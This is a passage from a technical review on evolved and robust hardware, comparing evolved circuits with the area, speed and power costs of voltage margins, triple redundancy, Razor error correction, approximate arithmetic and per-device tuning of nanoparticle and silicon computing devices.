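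An example from FPGAs is less favourable. An FPGA's look-up table is a small memory that holds the output for every input combination. *Evolving Static Hardware Redundancy for Defect Tolerant FPGAs* (Djupdal, 2008) describes making a defect-tolerant table either by applying a general technique derived from an evolved inverter or by evolving the table directly. The directly evolved one-input table had 14 transistors, compared with 20 in an ordinary, unprotected one. But it was slow, its output voltage varied over only a narrow range, and it stored data as a charge that leaked away. It would need a refresh circuit and an output gate to be usable, and the size comparison should include both. *Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware* (Canham and Tyrrell, 2002) reports that, on a real FPGA, including faults in the fitness test increased an oscillator's fault tolerance twelvefold.

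### A six-transistor gate in silicon

Stoica and colleagues were the first to manufacture a purpose-built chip with an evolved circuit layout. Their gate switches between NAND and NOR when the supply voltage changes between 1.8 and 3.3 volts. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and a NOR gate outputs 1 only when both are 0. Such gates are useful as spares on a processor because engineers can choose their function later to correct a design error.

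The evolved gate has six transistors. Stoica and colleagues describe it as more compact than a NAND and a NOR gate joined by a multiplexer, but do not say how many transistors that alternative needs. In ordinary CMOS it needs about 14, so the evolved gate uses about 57% fewer. The evolved gate also uses 40% fewer than the carry stage of the textbook adder, which has ten.

However, both conventional circuits are controlled by a separate signal, and they would need extra transistors to detect the supply voltage and respond to it. Stoica and colleagues knew of no conventional design that responded to supply voltage, so the evolved gate may well be the smallest available for its unusual specification.

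That specification has its own drawbacks. All gates on one supply line change function together, so choosing their functions individually would require separate lines. Switching energy is also proportional to the square of the voltage, so each output change takes about 3.4 times as much energy at 3.3 volts as at 1.8.

The search tested candidates only at the nominal temperature and supply voltages. It simulated each one for 1.5 seconds, long enough to expose gates that depended on leaking charge. Stoica and colleagues then tested the finished gate at −20 and 200 °C and with the supply 10% above and below nominal, and it passed. They do not say whether these tests used the chip or a simulation. If the gate also works between the tested points, it is robust with no more than the six transistors it needs in nominal conditions.

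Most of the other gates that the group evolved under nominal conditions also passed such tests. This is less surprising than it would be for the tone discriminator, because a logic gate only has to reach one of two voltage levels, and the group had already excluded one common cause of failure by allowing inputs to connect only to insulated terminals.

The supply test was harder for this gate than for an ordinary one. A 10% variation can raise the lower supply to 1.98 volts and reduce the higher one to 2.97, and the gate has to change from one function to the other somewhere between those values. An ordinary gate slows down if its supply sags from 3.3 to 2.5 volts, but this one might compute the wrong function.

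Measurements on the chip agreed well with the simulations for every sequence of inputs. The final circuit also worked in a simulation of another manufacturer's 0.5 µm process. Both results suggest the circuit may tolerate variation in manufacture, but Stoica and colleagues did not report how much the gates differed from chip to chip.

The evolved gate's published speed is low. The researchers evolved it for 1 kHz signals with a 40-picofarad load, and found that it also worked at 1 MHz with a 1-picofarad load, equivalent to about four similar gates. At 1 MHz, the output has up to 500 nanoseconds to change, and charging 1 picofarad to 3.3 volts in that time takes an average current of 6.6 microamps. An ordinary transistor a few micrometres wide in a 0.5 µm process can supply roughly a milliamp, enough to charge the same load in three or four nanoseconds. Nobody has published the evolved gate's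 maximum speed, which may be much higher than 1 MHz. But if 1 MHz is close to its limit, the gate is about a hundred times slower than normal logic.

Its unknown power consumption is a more serious gap. Unlike an ordinary CMOS gate, an unusual six-transistor circuit may draw current at rest for some inputs or at one of the supply voltages. If 10 microamps leaked through it at 3.3 volts, it would use 33 microwatts while idle, compared with about 11 microwatts to charge the 1-picofarad load a million times a second. On a chip with a million such gates, the leak alone would consume 33 watts. Until someone measures the current at rest, we can't conclude that this gate is better because it has eight fewer transistors.

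### Variation between transistors

In very small transistors, chance differences in the number and position of individual atoms alter the voltage at which each transistor switches. The standard deviation of this voltage is roughly

*σ* ∝ 1 / √(*WL*)

where *W* and *L* are the width and length of the transistor's controlling terminal. A transistor with half the width has about 1.4 times the spread. So there is a physical reason to expect robust circuits to need more silicon, whoever or whatever designs them.

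Hilder's 2010 University of York thesis, *Evolving Variability Tolerant Logic*, studied this effect with simulated 35-nanometre transistors. Hilder's colleague James Walker had evolved new layouts for two common gates, an XOR with ten transistors and an XNOR with eight. The conventional versions had nine each. Hilder then used a genetic algorithm to choose the width of every transistor. The evolved layouts needed less transistor area and less power than the conventional ones, but they were much slower and varied more.

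The most extreme case was a low-power version of the evolved XOR gate, whose delay ranged from 190 to 322 picoseconds across 50 random sets of transistors. The delay of a fast version of the conventional gate ranged only from 80 to 86 picoseconds. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the layout because it uses the slowest evolved version and the fastest conventional one. Hilder also points out that the conventional gates were larger and used more power, which by itself reduces variation. The evolved gates may therefore have achieved much of their power advantage by sacrificing reliable timing.

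In the main experiment, Hilder kept conventional layouts and made variation part of the fitness test from the start. The genetic algorithm adjusted the transistor widths of four gates from a free library designed for a 45-nanometre process. Each candidate ran with 50 random sets of transistors, and the best design of each kind later ran with 100,000. The improvements over the library's versions were:

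| Gate | Average delay | Power | Range of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 12.6% | 14.5% | 91.7% |
| NAND | 1.4% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| OR | 11.8% | 4.0% | 96.1% |
| XOR | 9.0% | 27.6% | 32.1% |

The 96.1% improvement in the last column means that the old range of the OR gate's delays was nearly twice the new one, since it fell from 5.0 to 2.6 picoseconds. The slowest of the 100,000 OR gates took 17.2 picoseconds, compared with 21.2 before. This is valuable because a clock has to allow for the slowest gates on a chip.

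All four gates became faster and more consistent and used less power, so the library's versions were not the best possible for these transistors. The library's designers had worked with a different process, so part of the gain probably came from adapting the widths to new transistors. The NAND gate improved least, and Hilder suggests that engineers had already optimised it thoroughly because it is small and widely used. To measure how much speed and power efficiency robustness sacrifices, researchers would have to run a second search that adjusts the same gates for speed and power alone. The search's six goals did not include area, so the new gates might be larger than the old ones.

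The gains did not always depend on evolution. In an earlier test on another library's NAND gate, Hilder found that a simple method that always takes the best single step needed only 19 generations to reach some of the same final designs as the genetic algorithm. On the more complicated XOR gate, the simple method got stuck at designs that were worse than the genetic algorithm's on every measure except area.

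One of Hilder's flip-flops improved so much that Hilder checked the test, which turned out to change the data and the clock at the same moment. In normal use, the data has to change first. The evolved flip-flops failed a test with realistic timing, so their apparent savings came from the incomplete test and were unrelated to robustness.

### Hardware designed with newer AI

Since 2024, researchers have also used neural networks and language models to design unconventional hardware. That year, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University published designs for wireless chips with metal patterns that look almost random to an engineer. A neural network predicts how a pattern will carry high-frequency signals, which is much faster than running a full simulation. A search program then uses these predictions to choose a pattern. The group had some of the designs manufactured.

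*Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes a similar method for metasurfaces, which are thin sheets of small repeated circuits that filter or absorb radio waves. The researchers built three metasurfaces. The method produced a filter design with a −3 dB bandwidth of 54%, where bandwidth is the range of frequencies at which at least half the power gets through.

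These devices have unconventional shapes, but their designs should transfer between copies much better than Thompson's tone discriminator did. The search relies on how metal of a given shape carries waves, an effect that the simulations include and that a manufacturer can reproduce quite accurately. It doesn't test designs on an individual chip, so it can't exploit that chip's quirks.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, worked within the ordinary rules of digital design. It uses language models to propose changes to a program or circuit description, and automatic tests to select among them. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, a chip for AI calculations. The new version had to pass checks that it still computed the same function, and Google's chip designers confirmed that it did. This kind of saving sacrifices no reliability, because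 the old circuit was larger than the rules required. The saving was small, and Google DeepMind noted that the standard software used later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

### Area, speed, power and operating envelope

The table covers the robust or damage-tolerant evolved circuits with the most complete figures. A dash marks a missing measurement.

| Circuit | Researchers | Size | Speed | Power | Conditions tested |
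|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator with clock | Thompson and Layzell | — | Responds within a few input cycles | — | Four chips; down to −50 °C; upper limit — |
| Two-bit multiplier, simulated | Miller and Hartmann | At least 7 gates, against 6 with fixed errors | — | — | Random gate errors; temperature and supply — |
| Low-pass filter, built | Kim and colleagues | 9 or 10 components, with or without tolerance | Set by the specification | No supply needed; signal loss about 4–9% in voltage | One damaged component; temperature — |
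| Arctangent circuit, simulated | Rojec | 9 parts, against 40 for a robust conventional circuit | — | — | One disconnected part; temperature and supply — |
| NAND/NOR gate, manufactured | Stoica and colleagues | 6 transistors, against an estimated 10 to 14 | 1 MHz into 1 picofarad; maximum — | — | −20 and 200 °C; supply ±10%; spread between chips — |
| OR gate with evolved widths, simulated | Hilder | 6 transistors, as in the library; area — | 15.6 picoseconds on average, against 17.5 | 4.0% better than the library gate | 100,000 random sets of transistors; temperature and supply range — |

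## What safety margins and redundancy cost in conventional chips

Hardly any of the robust evolved circuits come with figures for speed and power, but engineers have measured for decades how reliability affects speed and power in conventional chips. They make these chips reliable in two main ways. Margin is spare time or voltage that keeps a sound chip working correctly when it is slow, hot or short of voltage, so it provides robustness. Redundancy is spare circuitry that keeps a chip working correctly when a part fails or radiation flips a bit, so it mostly provides fault tolerance.

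### Designing for the worst case

Manufacturing variation makes some chips slower than others, and the transistors in any chip switch more slowly when it is hot or its supply voltage drops. In worst-case design, engineers calculate the delay of every signal path for a slow chip at its highest rated temperature and lowest rated voltage. The slowest path sets the clock period for every copy they sell.

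Bull, Das and colleagues (2011), in *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction*, rated a 65-nanometre processor at 724 MHz by assuming slow silicon at 125 °C, with the 1-volt supply down to 0.9 volts. In the laboratory, a typical chip at the full 1 volt ran an ordinary program without errors until the clock reached 1.1 GHz. A clock cycle lasts 1.38 nanoseconds at the rated speed and 0.91 at 1.1 GHz, so about a third of each rated cycle was spare under those conditions. Less was spare for a program that Bull and colleagues wrote to strain the chip. At 1.1 GHz, signals arrived late at 249 of the monitored points, compared with four for the ordinary program.

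The safety margin has to cover manufacturing differences, heat, ageing, dips in supply voltage, interference between wires and an unsteady clock, as well as errors in the engineers' simulations and test equipment. Bull and colleagues note that the worst combination occurs extremely rarely, if at all, yet a chip carries the margin for its whole life. A sensor on the chip can track slow changes such as heating, so that the chip can adjust its voltage, but a supply dip can develop within a few clock cycles, before the adjustment takes effect.

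Engineers can also keep the clock speed and raise the voltage, since transistors switch faster at a higher voltage. Das, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction*, added up the allowances for a 180-nanometre processor running at 120 MHz. The slowest of their 33 chips began to fail at 1.76 volts at room temperature. Heating it to 105 °C raised the requirement by 0.1 volts, to 1.86. An allowance for a supply dip of 10% of the nominal 1.8 volts brought it to 2.04. A more typical chip began to fail at 1.63 volts at room temperature, so 2.04 volts is 25% more than it needs at that temperature.

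### The power cost of extra voltage

Charging a wire of capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* takes an energy of *CV*², because the supply delivers a charge of *CV* at voltage *V*. Half of this energy becomes heat in the transistor that charges the wire, and the rest becomes heat when the wire discharges. For a whole chip, the switching power is *P* = *α C V*² *f*, where *C* is now the chip's total capacitance, *α* is the fraction of it that charges in an average clock cycle, and *f* is the clock frequency. Raising the voltage by 10% therefore raises switching power by 21% (1.1² = 1.21). Leakage, which the formula leaves out, also rises with voltage.

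In the typical chip that Das and colleagues measured, raising the voltage from 1.63 to 2.04 volts increased power by 54%, from 104.5 to 160.5 milliwatts, close to the 57% expected from the formula. Of the extra 56 milliwatts, about 27 came from the safety margin for supply dips, 17 from the margin for slower chips in the batch, and 11 from the margin for heat.

Later commercial chips have sizeable margins too. In *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020), three X-Gene 2 server processors ran standard benchmark programs, one core at a time, below their nominal supply of 980 millivolts. The programs still ran correctly with at least 9.7% less voltage on two chips and 8.2% less on the third. This corresponds to power savings of 18.4% and 15.7%, as the square law predicts. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside many AI processors, has a margin of 19% of the nominal voltage, according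 to *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021). Removing that margin cut power by a third, and lowering the voltage further flipped bits. In *Evaluating the effects of reducing voltage margins for energy-efficient operation of MPSoCs* (2022), do Nascimento, Georgiou and colleagues ran a commercial multicore chip beyond its maker's limits and saved up to 27% of its energy at equal performance.

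Some of this overhead is useful. Voltage that a new chip can do without in a cool laboratory may be necessary for the same chip after five years in a hot cabinet. Misjudging how far the voltage can be lowered is also dangerous, because a small further reduction can cause many more errors. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), on running graphics processors at low voltage, models the likelihood of timing faults as growing exponentially as the margin shrinks.

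### Triple redundancy

Extra voltage does not stop a particle of radiation from flipping a stored bit or sending a false pulse through the logic. The usual protection is triple modular redundancy: three copies of a circuit do the same work, and a voter passes on the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are, which has the probability

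3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each copy fails 1% of the time, triple redundancy with majority voting fails about 0.03% of the time, or roughly 34 times less often than a single copy. This assumes that the voter is perfect and the copies fail independently. Heat slows all three copies together, so triple redundancy can't replace timing margin.

Three copies of a circuit can take much more area than expected, which is a little over three times the original. In *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers*, Wu, Rogenmoser and colleagues (2026) laid out several protected versions of a router, the part of an AI chip that passes data between processors. They designed the layouts for a 7-nanometre process but did not have them manufactured. They also placed each router in a complete tile with nine processor cores and their memory.

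| Parts in triplicate | Router area at 1 GHz | Router's top speed | Extra tile area | Extra tile power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 2.60 GHz | 0 | 0 |
| Whole router, voting only at the destination | 3.05× | 2.34 GHz | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Flip-flops only | 3.64× | 2.11 GHz | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Flip-flops and logic, with voting after every flip-flop | 7.04× | 1.33 GHz | 16.8% | 15.2% |

The most thorough version is large because it needs a voter for every copy of every flip-flop, and another circuit to collect the voters' error signals. These connections crowd the wiring, and the layout software had to add many amplifiers so that signals would arrive on time.

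Wu and colleagues then simulated more than a million faults per experiment. About 20% of single bit flips made the unprotected router fail, but none made the three protected versions fail. The two versions with lower overhead had other weaknesses. With triplicate flip-flops but shared logic, a false pulse in the logic could reach all three copies, and 0.3% of the faults in that test caused a failure. With three whole routers and no internal voting, one flipped bit could leave a router permanently out of step, so a later fault in another router left no correct majority. The 7.04× version failed only when two faults hit two copies of the same flip-flop in the same cycle.

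The protection that makes a router seven times larger adds only 16.8% to the tile's area, because the unprotected router occupies about 3% of it. The tile also kept its 1 GHz clock, since its slowest path is in a processor core. We therefore can't infer much about a whole chip's overhead from the ratio for one protected block unless we know how much of the chip needs protection.

FPGAs need more protection, because radiation can flip a configuration bit and rewire the circuit. In *Neutron Radiation Testing of RISC-V TMR Soft Processors on SRAM-based FPGAs*, Wilson, Wirthlin and Baker compared five small processors with triplicated versions. The protected versions needed 4.1 to 4.8 times as many look-up tables, and their top clock speed was 12.4% lower on average. They drew about 3.3 to 5.6 times as much power, according to the chip vendor's power reports. In a neutron beam, each protected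 processor was 20 to 76 times less likely to fail for the same dose, though the 76 is uncertain because it rests on only four failures. The result also depended on separate equipment, not included in the look-up table counts, that checked and repaired the configuration memory about twice a second.

Copying whole processors requires far fewer voters. Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024) tested *Trikarenos*, a manufactured 28-nanometre chip, under radiation. Its three small cores run the same program in step, and voters compare only their outputs. The voting had no observed effect on the target clock speed, though recovering from a mismatch takes up to 700 cycles. While locked together, the three cores do the work of one, but software can release them to run separate programs when reliability matters less. *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) reports that the control and voting hardware for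 such switchable cores takes up 9% of the area of a processor cluster. This falls to almost 1% if software handles recovery, but recovery is then much slower.

Memory can be protected without storing three copies. *Trikarenos* stores each 32-bit word in 39 bits, using a code that can correct any single flipped bit. This takes 22% more bits than the unprotected word, while three copies would take 200% more.

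### Hardened cells and selective protection

Designers can also protect individual cells. A radiation-hardened flip-flop in Cheng, Mirkhani and colleagues' *CLEAR* (2016) takes 2.0 times the area and 1.8 times the power of an ordinary one. *Fault Characterization and Hardening of Combinational Standard Cells Using 3D-TCAD Simulations* (2026) proposes a NAND gate with three extra transistors and about 6% more delay in simulation. The paper reports a 37.5% increase in transistors, but its conventional gate has six, so three more is a 50% increase. *Soft-Error Characterization and Hardening Trade-offs in Static PCHB Asynchronous Circuits* (2026) found that duplication adds 81.6% more transistors on average to a family of gates that work without a clock.

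Some methods protect a circuit by slowing it down. *SERAD* (2020) compares triple redundancy with a filter that ignores short pulses. The filter needs less area and power, but it delays signals by twice the length of the longest pulse it has to block. Triple redundancy did not significantly affect speed in that comparison, but it nearly halved the top speed of the 7-nanometre router.

Protecting only the parts of a chip that matter can greatly reduce the overhead. Cheng and colleagues injected over nine million bit flips into two processor designs. In the larger one, flips in 39% of the flip-flops never affected any of the test programs. They then compared 586 combinations of protective methods. The best general-purpose combination hardened some flip-flops, added parity checks to others and repeated work after an error. It made silent errors 50 times rarer without reducing speed, and used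 2.1% more energy in the larger processor and 6.1% more in the smaller one. Only hardening selected flip-flops took 3.1% more energy in the larger processor and 7.3% more in the smaller one.

The choice of which flip-flops to protect depends on the test programs, so a program that uses the processor differently may rely on flip-flops that the designers left unprotected. *Partial TMR for Improving the Soft Error Reliability* (2024) reports 25 ways of choosing which parts of an FPGA design to triplicate, some of which made the design more vulnerable than it was with no protection. Simplifying the redundant arithmetic can also save area and power. The multiplier in *HPR-Mul* (2024) uses approximate computing and needs on average 44% less area and 45% less power than one with ordinary triple redundancy, but has 5% more delay.

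### Razor: running with less margin

Das and colleagues recovered much of the voltage margin with Razor, a technique from the University of Michigan and the chip designer ARM. A Razor processor runs at a voltage that is occasionally too low, and repairs the resulting errors:

1. A controller lowers the supply voltage until a few signals arrive after the clock tick.
2. At the tick, the main flip-flop stores whatever value is present. A second memory element, the shadow latch, stores the same signal about 3 nanoseconds later, when even a late signal has settled.
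3. A comparator checks the two values. If they differ, the signal was late and the main flip-flop holds the wrong value.
4. The processor copies the shadow latch's value into the main flip-flop, cancels any work that used the wrong value, and continues. This takes a few clock cycles.
5. The controller counts the errors and adjusts the voltage to keep them rare.

The shadow latch must always be right, so the designers still have to set a minimum voltage at which it meets its own, later deadline in the worst case. Razor also creates a problem with very fast paths, because a signal from the next cycle could arrive before the shadow latch has stored the current one. The designers added 2,388 delay elements to slow these paths. Only 207 of the 2,801 flip-flops lay at the end of a path slow enough to need Razor, and the total power overhead was under 3%.

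The typical chip used 35% less power at the voltage where it first failed than at the worst-case voltage. The saving rose to 44% when the controller let errors occur in 0.1% of cycles. Below that voltage, repairing errors soon uses more energy than the lower voltage saves. The average saving across the 33 chips was about 50%.

Bull and colleagues applied the idea to a faster processor. When a signal changes around the clock tick, their detectors flag it and the processor repeats the affected instruction at half speed. At 1 GHz, the highest power that any of their 87 chips drew on the ordinary program fell from 100 to 48 milliwatts, the 52% reduction reported in the paper's abstract, and the mean fell by 40%.

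That comparison somewhat overstates Razor's savings. The baseline was the same processor at 1.2 volts, including its error-handling hardware, which added 9.4% to the power. Without that hardware, the baseline would be about 91 milliwatts and the reduction about 47%. The baseline voltage was also above the 1.1 volts that the manufacturing process allows for long-term use, because the processor was running at 1 GHz, well above its rated speed. Razor reduced mean power by 24% compared with an idealised scheme that adjusts each chip's voltage but can't correct errors, which is a better measure of what error correction adds.

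### Successors of Razor

Recent designs target voltages just above the minimum at which transistors switch. This near-threshold operation can save a great deal of energy, but delays vary widely and late signals are common, so frequent repairs add substantial overhead. *Dynamic Slack-Aware Clocking for Near-Threshold Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* (2026) proposes predicting which operations will be slow and giving them extra clock cycles in advance. This keeps the clock fast and avoids repeating work.

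Software can also check for errors. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) adds checksums to the calculations of a radio system with many antennas. In a matrix multiplication, for instance, an extra row can hold the sum of the other rows. If the sum no longer matches afterwards, there has been an error. The estimated saving in switching energy is about 70%, which by the square law means lowering the voltage by about 45%. The estimate is analytical and not based on a particular manufacturing process, so it is much weaker evidence than the measurements on Razor chips.

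*GAVINA* (Fornt, Fontova-Musté and colleagues, 2025) lowers the voltage only for the least significant parts of each multiplication, where an error changes the result very little. Its error model predicts 20% better energy efficiency with negligible loss of accuracy on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Lowering the voltage of an FPGA's memory blocks also causes errors. *VolTune* (2026) cites an experiment in which the blocks' built-in error correction repaired over 90% of these errors.

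Unlike Razor, *GAVINA* doesn't restore the exact result. Part of its saving therefore comes from a looser specification.

### Evolved arithmetic with a limit on error

Evolution has been particularly useful for circuits that are allowed to be slightly wrong. The size of the error is usually the worst-case error:

WCE = max | *O*(approximate) − *O*(exact) |

where *O* is the circuit's output, read as a number, and the maximum is over all inputs. A simple way to save gates within such a limit is to cut off the low end of a multiplication. An ordinary multiplier for two 8-bit numbers combines 64 one-bit products. Leaving out the ten in the four lowest columns changes the result by at most

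1×1 + 2×2 + 3×4 + 4×8 = 49

The largest product is 65,025, so the error is at most 0.08% of the full range. The circuit no longer needs those ten gates or the adders they feed.

Designers use evolution to look for less obvious savings, usually through Cartesian genetic programming, which represents a circuit as a grid of gates and mutates the gates and their connections. In the simple version that *ArithsGen* (2022) describes, the search starts from an exact circuit and accepts a mutated one only if its area is no larger and its worst-case error stays below the limit. It therefore accepts neutral mutations, which also helped in the search for a robust tone discriminator. *Designing Approximate Arithmetic Circuits with Combined Error Constraints* (2022) reports that evolutionary and other advanced searches give significantly better results than simpler approximation methods. According to *Evolutionary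 Algorithms in Approximate Computing* (2021), the EvoApprox8b library contains hundreds of approximate adders and multipliers with different trade-offs between error and power.

The error limit is reliable because the search can simulate all 65,536 combinations of two 8-bit inputs. For larger circuits, *Multi-Objective Coevolution of Prompts and Templates for Circuit Approximation* (2026) notes that researchers use formal proofs or only estimate the error. *CircuitsDNA* (2026) describes evolved 8-bit multipliers that switch between four accuracy modes, each with its own error limit. Every selected design met all four limits. Some had less error than the limits allowed, because all four modes share the same gates and a mutation that saves area in one mode can break the limit in another.

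These circuits use the same gates, voltages and clock as conventional ones, so they should work on any chip that a conventional multiplier works on. They save power by meeting an easier specification, not by relying on the physics of a particular device, so they don't help someone who needs exact products.

### Processors that silently miscalculate

Experience in large data centres suggests that trimming margins too far is risky. In silent data corruption, a program finishes normally but its output is wrong. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's machines that about 5,000 of every million processors and AI chips are defective despite passing the factory's tests, compared with the 100 to 500 the industry expects. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, and Computer Architecture Today,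 a blog for computer architects, gives the same rate for cloud companies generally. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, study the problem in graphics processors that train language models.

The defective processors in Google's tests produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. A data centre with 100,000 processors would contain about 100 such chips. If each erred at the median rate, the data centre would produce about two wrong results a day with no warning.

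This is only indirect evidence that margins are too thin. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects that tests missed, including some that develop early in a chip's life. Among the suspect chips that Google returned for analysis, 29% had failed early in life and 28% had defects that factory tests did not cover. The makers could not reproduce the fault in another 36%. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing* (Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2024) also lists ageing and marginal defects among the causes.

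Margins do matter for marginal defects. A slightly faulty connection may only slow a signal down, and the result stays correct as long as the delay fits within the spare time. A wider margin would hide some of these defects and a narrower one would expose more, but nobody has published how many. Razor would catch some of the late signals, but only where designers have placed detectors. Bull and colleagues monitored 17% of their flip-flops, chosen because they are on the slowest paths in defect-free chips, but a defect can slow any path. Full duplication would detect far more, but Mitra and colleagues think it takes too much area and energy for ordinary computing, and propose better testing instead.

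### Costs of methods and the price of robustness

All these figures measure the overhead of particular methods, and the methods differ enormously. Protection against radiation made one router seven times larger, while a careful selection of measures made silent errors in a processor 50 times rarer and used only 2.1% more energy. The two designs have different functions and targets, so the comparison is rough. But Das and colleagues kept the processor, task and clock speed the same and still cut energy by about half with correct results, so most of the extra energy used by running at the worst-case voltage was avoidable. The measured figures are only upper limits on CR, the lowest cost of a robust design.

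The figures can also be too low. Experiments that remove a voltage margin leave the circuit unchanged, and the unprotected router and processors are clocked designs that follow the usual digital rules. These circuits may not be the smallest that could do the job on one chip at one temperature. If unconstrained designs for those nominal conditions could be much smaller, the full overhead of robustness would include that difference, which measurements on conventional chips can't detect.

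## Tuning each device to keep its physical advantages

Conventional chips carry margin because every copy has to work at the same rated speed and voltage. Thompson and Layzell similarly looked for one configuration that would work on several FPGAs. An engineer can instead tune each device separately, so that its configuration doesn't have to work on any other device. Razor does this on a small scale by adjusting each chip's voltage.

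Tuning is worthwhile if

*S* > (1 + *n*)*T* + *E*

where *S* is the saving over the device's life compared with a robust design, *T* is the cost of tuning and testing the device once, *n* is the number of times somebody has to repeat this, and *E* is the cost of any tuning equipment built into the device.

### Seven hours per chip

When Thompson moved the tone discriminator to another part of its chip, evolution restored perfect performance in 100 generations. With 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, this took

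100 × 50 × 5 s = 25,000 s

or about seven hours. The figure is only a rough guide to *T*, because a different chip might need more or less tuning than a different corner of the same one. At this rate, one test rig could tune ten chips in about three days. A million chips would take it almost 800 years, and a thousand rigs would still need more than nine months.

The search also uses energy. If the computer running it draws 100 watts, a seven-hour search uses 2.5 million joules. A tuned circuit that saved one milliwatt would have to run for 79 years to save that much.

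The process could be shortened by testing only the 50 existing circuits, which takes 250 seconds. One of them was already almost perfect in the new position, which may be enough where a tiny error does no harm. Thompson also pointed out that the search can be much faster for high-speed tasks, since the slow tones made each test long. If each test took five milliseconds, the same 5,000 tests would take 25 seconds.

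Temperature is harder to handle. The tuned discriminator worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, so covering 0 to 80 °C would take at least eight configurations. If each needed seven hours of tuning at its own temperature, tuning one chip would take 56 hours. The eight configurations would fit in 14,400 bits of memory, but the chip would also need a thermometer and would have to pause to switch between them.

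This kind of tuning is therefore reasonable for a few laboratory instruments in an air-conditioned room, especially if the tests are quick. It makes little sense for a cheap part that sells in the millions, or for a car's electronics, which may start a journey below freezing and be hot half an hour later.

### The Twente nanoparticle network

Some devices have to be tuned individually because no two copies are alike. Bose, Lawrence and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands built a logic gate from a random cluster of gold particles (*Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic*, 2015). They used up to 100 particles, each 20 nanometres across, with insulating molecules between them. A particle this small acts as a single-electron transistor because one extra electron on it repels the next. Electrodes around the cluster supplied two inputs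 and six constant control voltages.

The researchers evolved the six voltages and left the cluster itself unchanged. Each voltage was a gene, and the search kept and recombined the sets that worked best. By changing the voltages, the researchers could make the same cluster compute any logical function of two inputs. According to *Researchers use disordered matter for computation, evolving breakthrough nanoparticle Boolean logic network* (2015), a Phys.org report, the search almost always found a gate in fewer than 200 generations. The search took about an hour, mainly because the input signals were slow. New Atlas reported that adjusting the voltages could also make a heavily damaged cluster usable again.

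Bose and colleagues estimate that a conventional version of this reconfigurable gate would need about ten transistors. In a dense modern process, these would occupy roughly 0.1 square micrometres, about twice the area of 100 such particles. But this comparison leaves out the refrigerator and the wires and circuits that supply six control voltages. The cluster worked at about 0.3 kelvin above absolute zero, because at higher temperatures heat lets electrons jump between particles regardless of the voltages. In the University of Twente's press release, *Darwin on a Chip*, team leader Wilfred van der Wiel called the work a proof of principle.

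The group then moved to silicon. Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* describes a 2020 device with eight electrodes around a patch of silicon containing boron atoms. The researchers tuned it with deep learning instead of evolution. They trained an ordinary neural network to imitate the device, then used that network to calculate which control voltages would produce the function they wanted. These devices normally ran at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

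Leaving out a cleaning step allowed the silicon devices to work at room temperature. In *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, Kareem, Cassola and colleagues (2026) explain that an acid wash followed by gentle heating had left few defects on the silicon surface. At room temperature, the clean silicon conducted almost like a plain resistor, which can't compute anything interesting. Without the wash, many defects remain and trap mobile charge, so the current depends on the voltages in a much more complicated way. Kareem and colleagues used such a device as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and as the opposite gate, XNOR.

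They also conclude that this behaviour does not require a random arrangement of atoms, although the group had earlier believed it did. If manufacturers can control the surface and the doping well enough, future devices may be similar enough to share one set of voltages instead of each needing its own tuning.

For *In-materia speech recognition* (2024), Zolfagharinejad, Büchel and colleagues sent recordings of spoken digits through one room-temperature device 64 times, each time with different random control voltages. They then trained a small neural network on the 64 outputs and ran it on an experimental IBM chip. The device and chip recognised 96.2% of the digits, compared with 98.5% when software ran the neural network. They did not have to tune the device, but the network works only with the device whose outputs it learned from. They call it a disadvantage that settings can't be copied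 from one device to another, but say this might help where privacy matters. According to the University of Twente's *Material that listens*, Van der Wiel hopes to see the technology in hearing aids. Hearing aids would suit individual tuning better than most products, since audiologists already fit each one to its user and body heat keeps its temperature fairly steady.

### Physics-aware training

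A genetic algorithm receives one score per test, which makes it slow when a device has thousands of adjustable settings. Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates in one pass how changing each setting would affect the error. This requires a formula for the whole system, and nobody has an exact one for a real device. Engineers can train the settings in a simulation instead, but those settings may then fail on the hardware.

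Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, combined the two in a method they call physics-aware training:

1. The experimenters feed the input data and the current settings into the real device.
2. The device transforms them physically, and instruments measure the output.
3. A computer compares the measured output with the intended one and calculates the error.
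4. A digital model of the device estimates the gradient, meaning how the error would change with each setting.
5. The computer adjusts the settings slightly in the direction that should reduce the error, and the cycle repeats with new data.

A device with one setting, *θ*, shows why this works. Suppose the real output is 2.2*θ*, the model wrongly predicts 2.0*θ*, and the target is 1. Training in simulation stops at *θ* = 0.5, where the real output is 1.1, and no amount of further training removes the 10% error. Physics-aware training changes the setting by

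−*η* × 2.0 × (measured output − 1)

where *η* is a small step size. The factor 2.0 comes from the model and is slightly wrong, but the error in the brackets comes from the device. The changes stop only when the real output is 1, at *θ* ≈ 0.455. With many settings, the estimated gradient only has to point closer to the true direction than to its opposite.

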